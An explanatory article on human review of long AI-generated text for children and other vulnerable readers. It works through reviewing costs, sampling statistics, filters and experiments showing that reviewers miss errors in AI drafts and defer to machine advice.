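# Human review of long AI-generated text for children and other vulnerable readers

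## What human review of long AI-generated text involves

In human review of AI-generated text, a person reads what a language model has written and can correct, block or report it, before or after it reaches its reader. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write stories, health advice and school material as well as short answers. A text of several paragraphs or more is usually called long-form output, but researchers' thresholds vary widely. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) call a summary long if it has at least 150 words, while in *LCFO*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reserve "long" for texts of more than 5,000 words.

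Suppose a company runs a bedtime-story service. A parent enters a child's name, age and a wish for the story, such as a fox or a lost boat, and a model writes a new story of about 2,000 words for that child. One editor can review a printed picture book before the publisher sells it to fifty thousand families. If the service writes stories for the same number of families, reviewing them all means reading about 100 million words, because an editor who has read one story knows little about the next.

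### Where a person can step in

The company can bring in people at four points: during the model's training, before the model's release, before each story's delivery, and after delivery.

During training, people rate sample outputs or pick the better of two, and the developer adjusts the model so that it writes more of what they preferred. Their ratings affect every story the model writes later, but no rater sees the story that a given child gets. Long samples are also tedious to read, so developers have a reason to let software do part of the work. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 6,000 long answers as examples for training models to write at length. They checked by hand that over 95% of the selected requests called for several thousand words. For the answers, they describe automatic cleaning, which removed about 0.2% because the text was too short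 or the writing process had failed.

To evaluate a model before release, the company writes test requests, collects the stories and has people read them. Even a small evaluation takes a lot of reading. Costa-jussà and colleagues compared three models on 306 long texts, which the models had expanded from summaries towards the length of the original documents. Three people rated each text, so ten analysts shared 918 readings. Of the 162 papers on long summaries that Krishna and colleagues surveyed, 73% had no human evaluation of such summaries. An evaluation can show the company a model's tendencies. For example, the company might find that the model writes frightening endings whenever the parent leaves out the child's age, and fix that. But it can't find out what the model will do with a request that nobody thought of testing.

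Only a check before delivery can stop a particular bad story from reaching a particular child. If a human editor does the check, the child has to wait and the company pays for a full reading of every story. It is cheaper to run an automatic filter first and pass only the stories it flags to a person, which is called escalation. In streaming moderation, a filter checks the text while the model is still writing and can stop it partway. This avoids the wait, but the filter has to assess the opening before the ending is written.

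After delivery, the company can read a sample of its stories or wait for complaints. Complaints are unreliable with this audience. A parent who reads aloud sees each sentence a moment before the child hears it and may well write in, but a six-year-old alone with a tablet almost certainly won't, and may not know that anything is wrong. Review at this stage is too late for a child who has already read the story, although it can still lead the company to change the model or withdraw similar stories.

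### What length does to the task

The most obvious effect of length is fatigue. Costa-jussà and colleagues estimate that the mental load on a reader peaks at around 2,500 words, a little more than one bedtime story. They inferred this from reading speeds and older research on attention rather than measuring it.

A longer text is also more likely to contain a fault. If each 100-word passage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a fault, independently of the others, a 2,000-word story (20 passages) has about a 2% chance of containing at least one, and a 70,000-word book (700 passages) has about a 50% chance. Real faults probably cluster, since a model builds on its earlier text and tends to repeat the faults in it, so these figures show only that the risk rises with length.

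Anyone can spot some faults, such as a swear word or the wrong dose of a medicine, by reading a single sentence. Other faults show up only when passages are compared. The simplest of these is contradiction. Costa-jussà and colleagues require that the details in one sentence of a long text don't contradict those in another, and a reviewer has to compare sentences to check this.

A bedtime story can be harmful even if every sentence is gentle and it contains no gore or forbidden words. For example, a lonely hedgehog hurts his paw by accident, and the other animals, who had ignored him, come and sit with him. He gets better and they drift off. Some pages later he hurts the paw again, this time on purpose, and the story ends with him warm and surrounded by friends. The plot makes self-harm look like a way to be loved, and a reader has to connect the beginning and the end to notice it.

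The number of pairs of passages that could contradict each other also grows much faster than the text. Twenty passages make 190 pairs, and 700 make 244,650. Readers rely on memory instead of comparing every pair, and memory is less reliable the further back the earlier passage is. An experiment by Bai and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that seeing the whole text matters. They had GPT-4o write long texts paragraph by paragraph from an outline, and the coherence score was 6% lower when it couldn't see the earlier paragraphs. The experiment tested writing, and GPT-4o itself gave the scores, so the result doesn't measure what human reviewers miss. But a reviewer who gets a single passage is in much the same position as a model that writes without the earlier text.

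Reviewing a long conversation differs from reviewing a single output of the same length. A reviewer can read a whole bedtime story before a child sees it, but a conversation reaches the reader one reply at a time, so nobody can check all of it in advance, though a person can step in between replies. The reader also writes part of the conversation. A girl's messages may reveal that she is ten, or that she has been crying, and an answer that would have been fine an hour earlier no longer is. A reviewer who sees only the model's replies will miss this, while one who sees both sides intrudes on the child's privacy, a problem that reviewing a bedtime story mostly avoids.

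### How long model output has become

Developers measure length in tokens, the pieces of text (often a word or part of a word) that a model reads and writes. With GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the request and the answer together had to stay under 2,048 tokens, which was too few for the bedtime story. Packt's *Understanding prompts completions and tokens*, part of a handbook on the model, equates this limit to roughly 1,500 words. A user in *Clarification for max_tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes documentation from the period that allowed 4,096 tokens on the newest models.

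By 2024 the official limits had risen much further, but the models' output did not reach them. Bai and colleagues gave eight models 48 prompts that asked for anything from 1,000 to 30,000 words, and all eight had a maximum output of about 2,000. When the prompts asked for more than 10,000 words, the average length fell because the models refused more often. *HelloBench* (2024), a test of long text generation, has similar results. The models wrote around 1,000 words when the prompt set no length. When it asked for more, only three of them wrote over 3,000, although most had a technical limit of 16,384 tokens.

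Bai and colleagues traced the shortfall to a lack of long examples in training. They trained one model, GLM-4-9B, on three sets of example answers with maximum lengths of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, and the resulting models could write about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. An outline-first method, in which GPT-4o planned the paragraphs and then wrote them in order, produced texts of up to about 20,000 words. Models trained on 6,000 long answers from that method could write more than 10,000 words in a single response. In a public log of ChatGPT conversations, over 1% of prompts asked for more than 2,000 words.

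Output limits in late 2026 are much higher. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) lists, in the entry for 18 November, a limit of 65,536 tokens in one uninterrupted stretch for the new model Gemini 4 Neon. That is about 39,000 to 52,000 English words, at the 60 to 80 words per hundred tokens given in Google's *Understand and count tokens*. A developer can have the model continue until input and output together reach 1,048,576 tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a limit of 128,000 output tokens for all current Claude models, four times that of the older Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for the company's flagship model, gives the same 128,000 limit.

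The number of words in a 128,000-token reply depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) equates a million tokens with roughly 555,000 words, which would make the reply about 71,000 words, as long as thirty-five bedtime stories. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives a rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token, which would make it 96,000 words, but that guide still cites a limit of 4,097 tokens, so the rule may be just as old.

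These are maximums, and typical texts will be far shorter. Google counts the model's "thinking", the working-out that precedes an answer, towards the total, and the 2024 tests showed that a model's output can fall well short of its documented limit. The limits also apply to a single reply. A conversation can be much longer, up to the context window, the total text that a model can take into account at once, which is 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra.

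Cost does little to limit the volume of AI-generated text. Anthropic charges from $0.50 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model. A 2,000-word story takes around 3,600 tokens, so generating it costs about a fifth of a cent, plus the cost of any thinking the model does first. Having a person read the story costs far more.

### What makes a context sensitive

A context is sensitive when a faulty passage can do serious harm because of who reads it or what it concerns. A young child may take a story's logic as a fact about the world. A cheerful and accurate page about eating less is useful to many people but could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A person in a crisis may write that everyone would be better off without them and get a polite reply that accepts the premise. Some readers also depend on the text. A patient who goes home after an operation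 with machine-written instructions and no nurse to ask will probably follow them as written.

An ordinary content rule catches little of this. It bans kinds of text, such as sexual material, threats or instructions for a crime, and a reviewer or filter can apply it without knowing anything about the reader. All the examples above would pass because they are lawful and polite, but they don't suit the people reading them. The hedgehog story might make a decent discussion piece for adults training as counsellors.

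A reviewer of sensitive text needs some information about the reader, which the story service may not have. An editor who sees that a parent typed "her grandmother died last week" can tell why a story about following Grandma to a peaceful island is a bad idea, while an editor who sees only the story will more likely find it touching.

### Automatic checkers and how to score them

Two kinds of automatic checker recur in the research. A guard model is trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and services use it as a filter. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output according to written instructions, and it assesses only what those instructions mention. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o grade long texts for relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. These six criteria made sense for their purpose, but none covers whether a text suits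 its reader, so the hedgehog story could score well on all of them.

Long text is also harder for filters to check. Adding harmless text around a harmful passage makes the passage a smaller share of the whole, an effect called dilution. For example, 100 harmful words make up all of a 100-word text but only 5% of a 2,000-word bedtime story. A service can respond by chunking, or cutting the text into pieces and checking each one separately. This makes the harmful passage easier to detect, but it doesn't help with the hedgehog story, where each piece looks harmless on its own.

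The results of any check, human or machine, depend on three numbers. Prevalence is the share of texts that contain the fault. Recall is the share of faulty texts the checker catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts it wrongly flags. Suppose the service delivers 100,000 stories and 100 of them are faulty, a prevalence of one in a thousand. A filter with 80% recall catches 80 and misses 20. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 good stories. The human reviewers must read 2,078 flagged stories, of which about one in 26 is faulty. They won't see any of the 20 missed stories unless somebody also samples the stories the filter passed.

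Reviewers may get used to false alarms and approve flagged stories too readily. They may also accept the machine's label without checking enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

Prevalence also depends on whether the unit is a story or a passage. If each of the 100 faulty stories has one bad passage out of twenty, one in a thousand stories is faulty, but only one in 20,000 passages is. A count by passage would miss a fault like the hedgehog's, which involves no bad passage.

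## Calculations of what reading and sampling can cover

Suppose the hypothetical bedtime-story service generates 10,000 stories a day, each 2,000 words long, and its editors read 250 words a minute. One story takes 8 minutes to read, and the day's output takes about 1,333 hours. Reading all of it would require 167 editors, each working eight hours without a break, every day of the year. The number of editors needed is proportional to the number of stories.

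### Reading speed and checking speed

The figure of 250 words a minute comes from research on ordinary reading. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English fiction at 260 words a minute on average and non-fiction at 238. Most adults read fiction at 200 to 320 words a minute, which would mean 130 to 208 editors. The participants were mostly university students, who may read faster than other people. In one of the studies, students read 248 words a minute, compared with 218 for a sample from the wider community.

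Checking is slower than reading, and Brysbaert left out studies of proofreading and of studying for facts. He does describe some older tests that are closer to an editor's job, in which students read short paragraphs and marked a word near the end that spoiled the sense. They read about 309 words a minute when the paragraphs were very easy. On a test with college-level text, students read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. Harder text probably explains some of the slower speeds with college-level text, but the odd words were also harder to notice, as errors usually are for an editor. At 130 words a minute, the service would need about 320 editors.

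Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, tracked the eye movements of 60 Swedish readers as they read 146-word pages under different instructions. Thorough reading took about 32% longer than ordinary reading, and checking for spelling mistakes took about 29% longer. The pages contained no mistakes, so none of the extra time was spent marking or correcting them. If the service's editors took 30% longer, it would need about 217 of them instead of 167. Readers also understood less when checking spelling. Their scores on five comprehension questions fell by about 0.7 points, roughly as much as when they skimmed. An editor looking for forbidden words may therefore be less likely than a parent reading for pleasure to notice what the hedgehog's second injury means.

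Editors could save time by skimming. In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, medical students read short clinical vignettes at 202 words a minute for comprehension and skimmed them at 471. About 90 editors could skim the day's stories, but with the loss of understanding that Strukelj and Niehorster measured. The slower speed is the better guide for a service that writes for patients. At that speed, 2,000 words of discharge advice take about ten minutes to read, and checking the doses takes additional time.

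### How faults add up

How many faults the editors would find depends on how often the model makes them. If each passage has a chance *p* of containing a fault, and the passages are independent, a text of *n* passages has at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one passage is faultless, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* are. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a text of 100 passages has about a 1% chance of containing a fault, and a bedtime story of 20 passages has about a 0.2% chance. At 10,000 stories a day, about 20 would contain a fault.

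*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same kind of multiplication for chatbots, calculating the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the chance of failure per response. The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In 9,000 responses per model to the same 90 prompts, GPT-OSS wrote gibberish 6.1% of the time. Gemma wrote almost none, but it failed to refuse in 14.1% of its responses, a much higher rate than GPT-OSS. A story service that counted only gibberish would pick Gemma, which might be the wrong choice.

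Faults in real passages aren't independent. If a faulty story typically has five bad passages, the 20 bad passages a day are in four stories instead of twenty. The average number of bad passages doesn't change, and *n* × *p* is still an upper limit on a story's chance of containing one, however strongly its passages depend on each other. Faults can also cluster across stories. For example, a model update might spoil every story about a lost boat, so that the service has two weeks with few or no bad stories and then 300 in one evening. The long-run average could still be about 20 a day, but a review team sized for that average would be too small that evening.

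### What a random sample can establish

The simplest way for the service to estimate its fault rate is to have editors read stories at random. Suppose they read *n* stories and find nothing wrong. If the true share of faulty stories were *r*, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean stories the editors can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance on medicines recommends the rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial.

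| Clean stories | Reading time | Upper bound on fault rate | Upper bound if editors catch half the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40 hours | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| 3,000 | 400 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 30,000 | 4,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The table includes the last column because a clean sample shows only that the editors found no faults. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reports zero side effects to ask how thorough the search was. If editors catch half the faults they read (a later section covers measured rates), establishing a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 60,000 clean stories and 8,000 hours of reading.

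Even then, the reading may fail to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, because the sample must contain no faults. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, editors who catch every fault have only a 5% chance of finding none in 30,000 stories. If it is 1 in 100,000, they have a 74% chance. So the service can expect this method to succeed only if its true rate is far below 1 in 10,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 tests has a 36.8% chance of finding no harm. In the story service, 167 perfect editors could read a full day's output and find no faults. They would know that the day's stories had none, but they would have only weak evidence that the model's fault rate was below 1 in 10,000.

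The rule also requires a random sample. If editors pull ten stories from each of 3,000 families, stories from the same family will resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the correction that Kaur describes divides the sample size by 1.9, so the 30,000 stories provide about as much information as 15,800 independently sampled ones. A sample of stories requested by staff is even worse, because parents may ask for different things. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries.

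Reports of test results can also leave it unclear whether they count prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, as Kaur points out, gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, and nobody outside the company can work out the rate of harm per response.

Checking whether a fix has worked takes a lot of reading too. Kaur calculates that the service would need about 3,679 prompts for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Reading the resulting 7,358 stories would take 981 hours, and 1% is a very high rate for a children's product.

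### Why the unsampled child gets no protection

This calculation and those that follow assume that 10 of the day's 10,000 stories are bad. The editors read a random 100, which takes 13 hours. Each bad story has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so on about nine days out of ten the editors see none of them. On average, about 100 bad stories go out by the time the editors find one. The sample gives the company a rough idea of its fault rate and, eventually, an example to learn from, but it does almost nothing for the children who get the other 9,900 stories.

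In the same 13 hours, the editors could cover more stories by reading one 100-word passage from each of 2,000. This is a sensible way to look for swear words, particularly if a model that swears once in a story tends to swear again. It can't catch the problem in the hedgehog story, because no single passage contains both injuries. If the injuries are in two of the story's twenty passages, an editor who reads two passages at random has a 1 in 190 chance of reading both. An editor who reads ten, half the story, has a 24% chance and must still make the connection. So if the editors find no faults in the excerpts, they can put an upper limit only on the rate of faults that fit inside an excerpt.

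### Sampling by risk

When editors read a simple random sample, they spend nearly all their hours on good stories. An inexpensive classifier can give each story a risk score, and the service can then sample high-risk stories more often. Bad stories will be overrepresented in that sample, so an estimate of their overall rate has to weight each sampled story by the inverse of its chance of selection.

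For example, the classifier marks 500 of the 10,000 stories as risky, including 8 of the 10 bad ones. The editors read 50 of the risky stories and 50 of the rest. Each risky story had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so it stands for 10 stories, while each of the others had a 1 in 190 chance and stands for 190. On average the editors find 0.8 bad stories, eight times as many as in a random sample of 100. Weighting each story by the number it stands for gives estimates that average the correct 10 bad stories a day, whereas without the weights the editors would conclude that the service sends out about 80.

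Pinterest uses this method daily to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three policy areas it raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by number of views alone. A language model labels the sample, and people check a subset of its labels. In a simulation, using the risk scores narrowed the uncertainty interval by about 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because very uneven weights let a few items dominate the estimate. With less accurate scores, the estimates stayed right on average but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

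The story service would have the same problem with uneven weights. If the editors pick one bad story from the low-risk group, their estimate for that day rises by 190. The hedgehog story would probably be in that group because its sentences are gentle. Its chance of selection would then fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 190. Risk-weighted sampling makes editors less likely to find the faults that the classifier misses. Dobi and colleagues add a small minimum weight so that every post has some chance of selection. Without it, the estimate would leave out anything that the classifier scored at zero.

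### Combining machine labels with human ones

A human sample is still needed when a machine labels all 10,000 stories, because the machine's count of bad stories can be far too high. A filter with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would flag 9 of the 10 bad stories and about 200 of the 9,990 good ones. The total of about 209 is 21 times the true number of bad stories. Dobi and colleagues monitor the false-positive rate closely for this reason. When one item in a thousand is bad, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

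If the service knows its filter's error rates, it can estimate the true share of bad stories with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening. The correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the share of stories flagged, then divides the result by the recall minus the false-positive rate. Here, (2.088% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) gives the correct share, 0.1%. But if the filter's true false-positive rate is 1.9% and the service believes it is 2%, the estimate is about minus one bad story a day.

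Prediction-powered inference gets around this by measuring the machine's errors as part of the estimate. In the version set out by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, people label a small random sample, and the machine labels both that sample and a much larger set:

estimate = average machine label on the large set − average of (machine label − human label) on the small set

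The estimate is right on average even if the machine is biased, because the second term removes the bias. The estimate's precision depends mainly on how much the machine's errors vary from text to text.

When a fault is common and the machine detects it accurately, machine labels save the editors a lot of reading. Suppose 30% of stories use words too hard for the child's age, and the machine agrees with the editors on 95% of stories and errs equally in both directions. If the editors read 1,000 stories and use only their own labels, the 95% interval for that share is about ±2.8 percentage points. Adding machine labels for another 10,000 stories narrows it to about ±1.7 points. Without the machine, the editors would have to read almost 3,000 stories to get the same precision.

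When faults are rare, adding machine labels can make the estimate less precise. Suppose one story in a thousand is bad and the service uses the filter described earlier. If editors read a thousand stories, the interval is roughly ±0.2 percentage points. Adding the filter's labels widens it to about ±0.9, because false alarms far outnumber real faults. *PPI++* (2023) acknowledges that inaccurate predictions can widen the interval and introduces a tuning weight that reduces the influence of poor machine labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, with a well-chosen weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. For the story service, the best weight is about 0.04, which makes the interval less than 2% narrower than without the filter, so the machine labels save almost no reading.

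Even these intervals are rough, because a thousand stories contain one bad story on average. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports "severe undercoverage" for an adaptive method of this family when events are rare and the labelling budget is limited. Its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

### Filtering before review

A filter can protect children even if it is almost useless for measuring the fault rate. The service holds back the 209 flagged stories until editors have read them, which takes three to four editors a total of 28 hours. About 200 families wait for a story that had nothing wrong with it, and one bad story still gets through.

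The number of bad stories that reach children depends on the filter's recall, which the editors can't tell from their own work. If the filter catches only 25% of bad stories, it flags 202 stories instead of 209, and the editors' daily reading falls from 28 hours to 27. They remove two or three bad stories, and seven or eight reach children. If the editors also read 100 of the unflagged stories a day, which takes another 13 hours, they will find a missed story about every 13 days at 25% recall and about every 98 days at 90%. A later section gives measured recall on long text.

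Editors miss faults too. The table gives the average number of bad stories, out of the day's ten, that would reach children.

| Review before delivery | Hours a day | Bad stories delivered, perfect editors | Bad stories delivered, editors catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 100 | 13 | 9.9 | 9.95 |
| Filter with 25% recall, then editors | 27 | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| Filter with 90% recall, then editors | 28 | 1 | 5.5 |
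| Editors read everything | 1,333 | 0 | 5 |

If editors catch only half the faults, reading every story stops an average of only 0.5 more bad stories per day than reading the 209 flagged by the better filter, and it takes almost fifty times as long. The company would then do better to spend money on improving the editors' accuracy than on hiring more editors. The table assumes that editors read flagged stories as carefully as any others, even though there are 22 false alarms for each real fault.

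### A library read in advance

In all these calculations, every child gets a new story. The service could instead have the model write a library of 1,000 stories and fill its 10,000 daily requests from that. Editors would read each story once before release, which would take 133 hours in total, and each story would then be delivered about ten times a day. Over a year, that is about an eighth of a second of reading per delivery, compared with eight minutes for a new story.

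That leaves room for more careful review. Three editors could each read the whole library, which would take 400 hours in total. If each catches half the faults independently of the others, together they miss an eighth. In practice, people tend to overlook the same subtle faults, so they would miss more. A bad story that survives review is sent out repeatedly. One such story in a library of 1,000 reaches ten children a day, as many as the ten bad stories did when nobody checked. But every complaint is then about the same story, and the service can stop the harm by withdrawing it.

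The main drawback of a library of reviewed stories is that they are hard to personalise. The service could insert the child's name after the review, but if a boy called Max gets a story about a lost dog called Max, the text no longer means what it did when the editor approved it. The service also has to pick a story for each request, and could still give a grieving child the one about following Grandma to a peaceful island. A library is no use for conversations, where each reply has to answer what the child has just written. Running out of stories is a minor problem, because a child who hears one a night will take nearly three years to get through the library, and an editor can read 20 new stories in under three hours.

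## Experiments on people checking AI-written text

Some of the calculations for the story service assumed that editors catch half the faults in the text they read. In experiments with model-written text, most groups of reviewers caught less than half, although the texts were short and the reviewers weren't professional editors.

### Doctors and drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to review in a sensitive context. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a typo in a medicine's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis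 for a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports an experiment in which 20 physicians reviewed AI-written drafts containing four errors. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and each error got past at least 13 physicians. Only one physician fixed all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

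Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four people per draft edited it but left the error in. A company that counts edits as proof of careful review would be wrong about those people. It could also misread a lack of edits. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that this may mean the draft was accurate or that nobody looked hard enough.

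The ketoacidosis draft shows why some errors are easy to miss. Ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of someone who lacks insulin, and it can cause vomiting and stomach pain. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and only five physicians flagged it. Every sentence in a reply like that can be true, so to see the problem, a physician has to work out the diagnosis from the parent's message and then notice that the reply never mentions it. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, also says that catching an omission requires the reviewer to recognise something that isn't there. An editor checking the hedgehog story faces a similar difficulty.

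Human review can work much better than this. The same review cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A likely reason is that a misheard word often looks odd on the page, and a doctor who has dictated a note already knows what it should say, while the editor of a new story has nothing to compare it with.

Biro and colleagues tested only four errors on 20 physicians from one region, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. They may have been less careful than they are at work, or more careful because researchers were watching. A later section covers the use of AI-written drafts with real patients.

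### Short answers with planted errors

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of an answer affects how well people judge it. Their 24 participants worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and logistics. Each read 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to items adapted from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking. An item might give a short statement about free speech and ask whether it depends on a certain assumption. Each answer contained step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion, and the participant judged whether the answer was correct.

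Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70, and the researchers sorted them into short, medium and long thirds. The table gives their estimates as recall and false-positive rate.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers caught (95% interval) | Correct answers rejected (95% interval) |
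|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (12.7–42.2%) | 28.5% (15.3–46.7%) |
| Medium | 54.2% (36.2–71.3%) | 18.9% (12.4–27.8%) |
| Long | 30.7% (16.9–49.1%) | 20.5% (7.3–45.8%) |

With short answers, the participants caught clearly fewer than half of the wrong ones, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin. So they mostly agreed with the model, and weren't just unsure.

The advantage of medium length is much less certain. The intervals for medium and long answers overlap, and with seven wrong answers spread over three groups, each group has only two or three on average. Each answer belonged to a different question, so one easy question among the medium answers could produce much of the difference. The statistical model adjusted for question difficulty, but it can't do that reliably with so few questions. As Friedman and colleagues describe it, the model did not adjust for some participants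 being better than others, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Even if the effect is real, the story service can't use it to decide how long a story should be. The longest answer was less than a tenth of the length of a bedtime story, and the errors were always in the same place. Participants could find them by comparing the last line with the reasoning above it, and some remarked that an answer seemed to switch at the end. An editor reading 2,000 words doesn't know where an error might be, or whether there is one. However, logic puzzles are hard for most people, and an editor may be better at judging children's stories than these participants were at judging deductions.

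### Automation bias

Neither experiment had a comparison group that did the same task without AI. Some participants may have missed an error because they trusted the machine, while others may have got the question wrong even without it. To measure automation bias, researchers need to compare how people make the same kind of judgement with good machine advice, bad advice and no advice.

Dratsch and colleagues tested how AI suggestions affected 27 radiologists' ratings of mammograms. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls this experiment the clearest estimate of the effect. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists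 rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Expertise helped, but even the experts got more than half of those cases wrong. Sánchez cautions that the size of the drop may be different in normal work, because the AI was simulated and made far more errors than products in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The bias may not be specific to machines, since physicians in another experiment did about equally badly when the same wrong advice supposedly came from a human expert.

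Automation bias could lead an editor at the story service to accept a story because a capable model wrote it or because a filter passed it. The second case has a parallel in an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (recall) was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and its test set had an unusually high share of errors, but it suggests that editors who sample unflagged stories shouldn't know that the filter has cleared them.

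Researchers have also tested automation bias with advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult the model. One group got normal suggestions. The other got suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases and reasoned less accurately. The course didn't fully protect the physicians from automation bias. It may have helped, but the trial couldn't show this because it included no untrained physicians for comparison.

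*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct machine advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below the level that people reached on their own. The review also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is because a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. If he is right, editors would overrule a filter much more readily about a swear word than about a plot.

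### Tired readers and rare faults

People who watch for infrequent signals tend to miss more of them as a session goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they first studied it in people watching displays rather than in readers. Biro and colleagues suggest that it may have affected the physicians in their study, whose attention may have slipped because most drafts were fine. The number of misses alone can't confirm this explanation.

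In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues such as fluency and accepted wrong but well-written answers. They also mixed up criteria they had been asked to keep separate, such as correctness and relevance. But each round changed both the tasks and the scoring method, so the study can't separate the effects of tiredness from those of harder material. Friedman and colleagues showed their items in random order, which would have let them look for a decline over time, but they hadn't yet thoroughly analyzed order effects.

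If reviewers of long text tire, short experiments will overstate what they catch. Suppose an editor catches 60% of faults in the first half-hour and 45% after that. A half-hour experiment would report 60%, but she would average about 46% over an eight-hour day. Costa-jussà and colleagues estimate that a reader's mental load peaks at around 2,500 words, which suggests that she might also tire within a single long text, but they inferred that figure too.

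People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect is separate from fatigue, so it can affect a rested editor too. It is best known from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, helps explain this. In the model, each story causes the editor some degree of unease, and she rejects every story above a certain threshold. Bad stories cause more unease on average, but the bell curves for good and bad stories overlap. In a training exercise where half the stories are bad, she might catch 80% of the bad ones and wrongly reject 20% of the good ones. A team with the same threshold, reading all 10,000 of the service's daily stories, would reject 1,998 good stories to stop 8 of the 10 bad ones, and the company would soon object. If the editors raised their threshold until they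 rejected only 2% of the good stories, they would catch only about 36% of the bad ones, even though they could still tell the two kinds apart just as well. If finding almost nothing also led them to skim, they would miss even more.

The 36% comes from the model and assumes curves of equal width, so it illustrates the direction of the effect rather than its size. None of the experiments above varied the share of faulty items to measure the effect, and all used shares far higher than a children's service should have.

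| Task | Faulty items |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis with faulty advice from a language model | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Judging short reasoning answers | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Rating mammograms after the first ten | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Editing replies to patients | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Story service, as assumed in the calculations | 10 of 10,000 (0.1%) |

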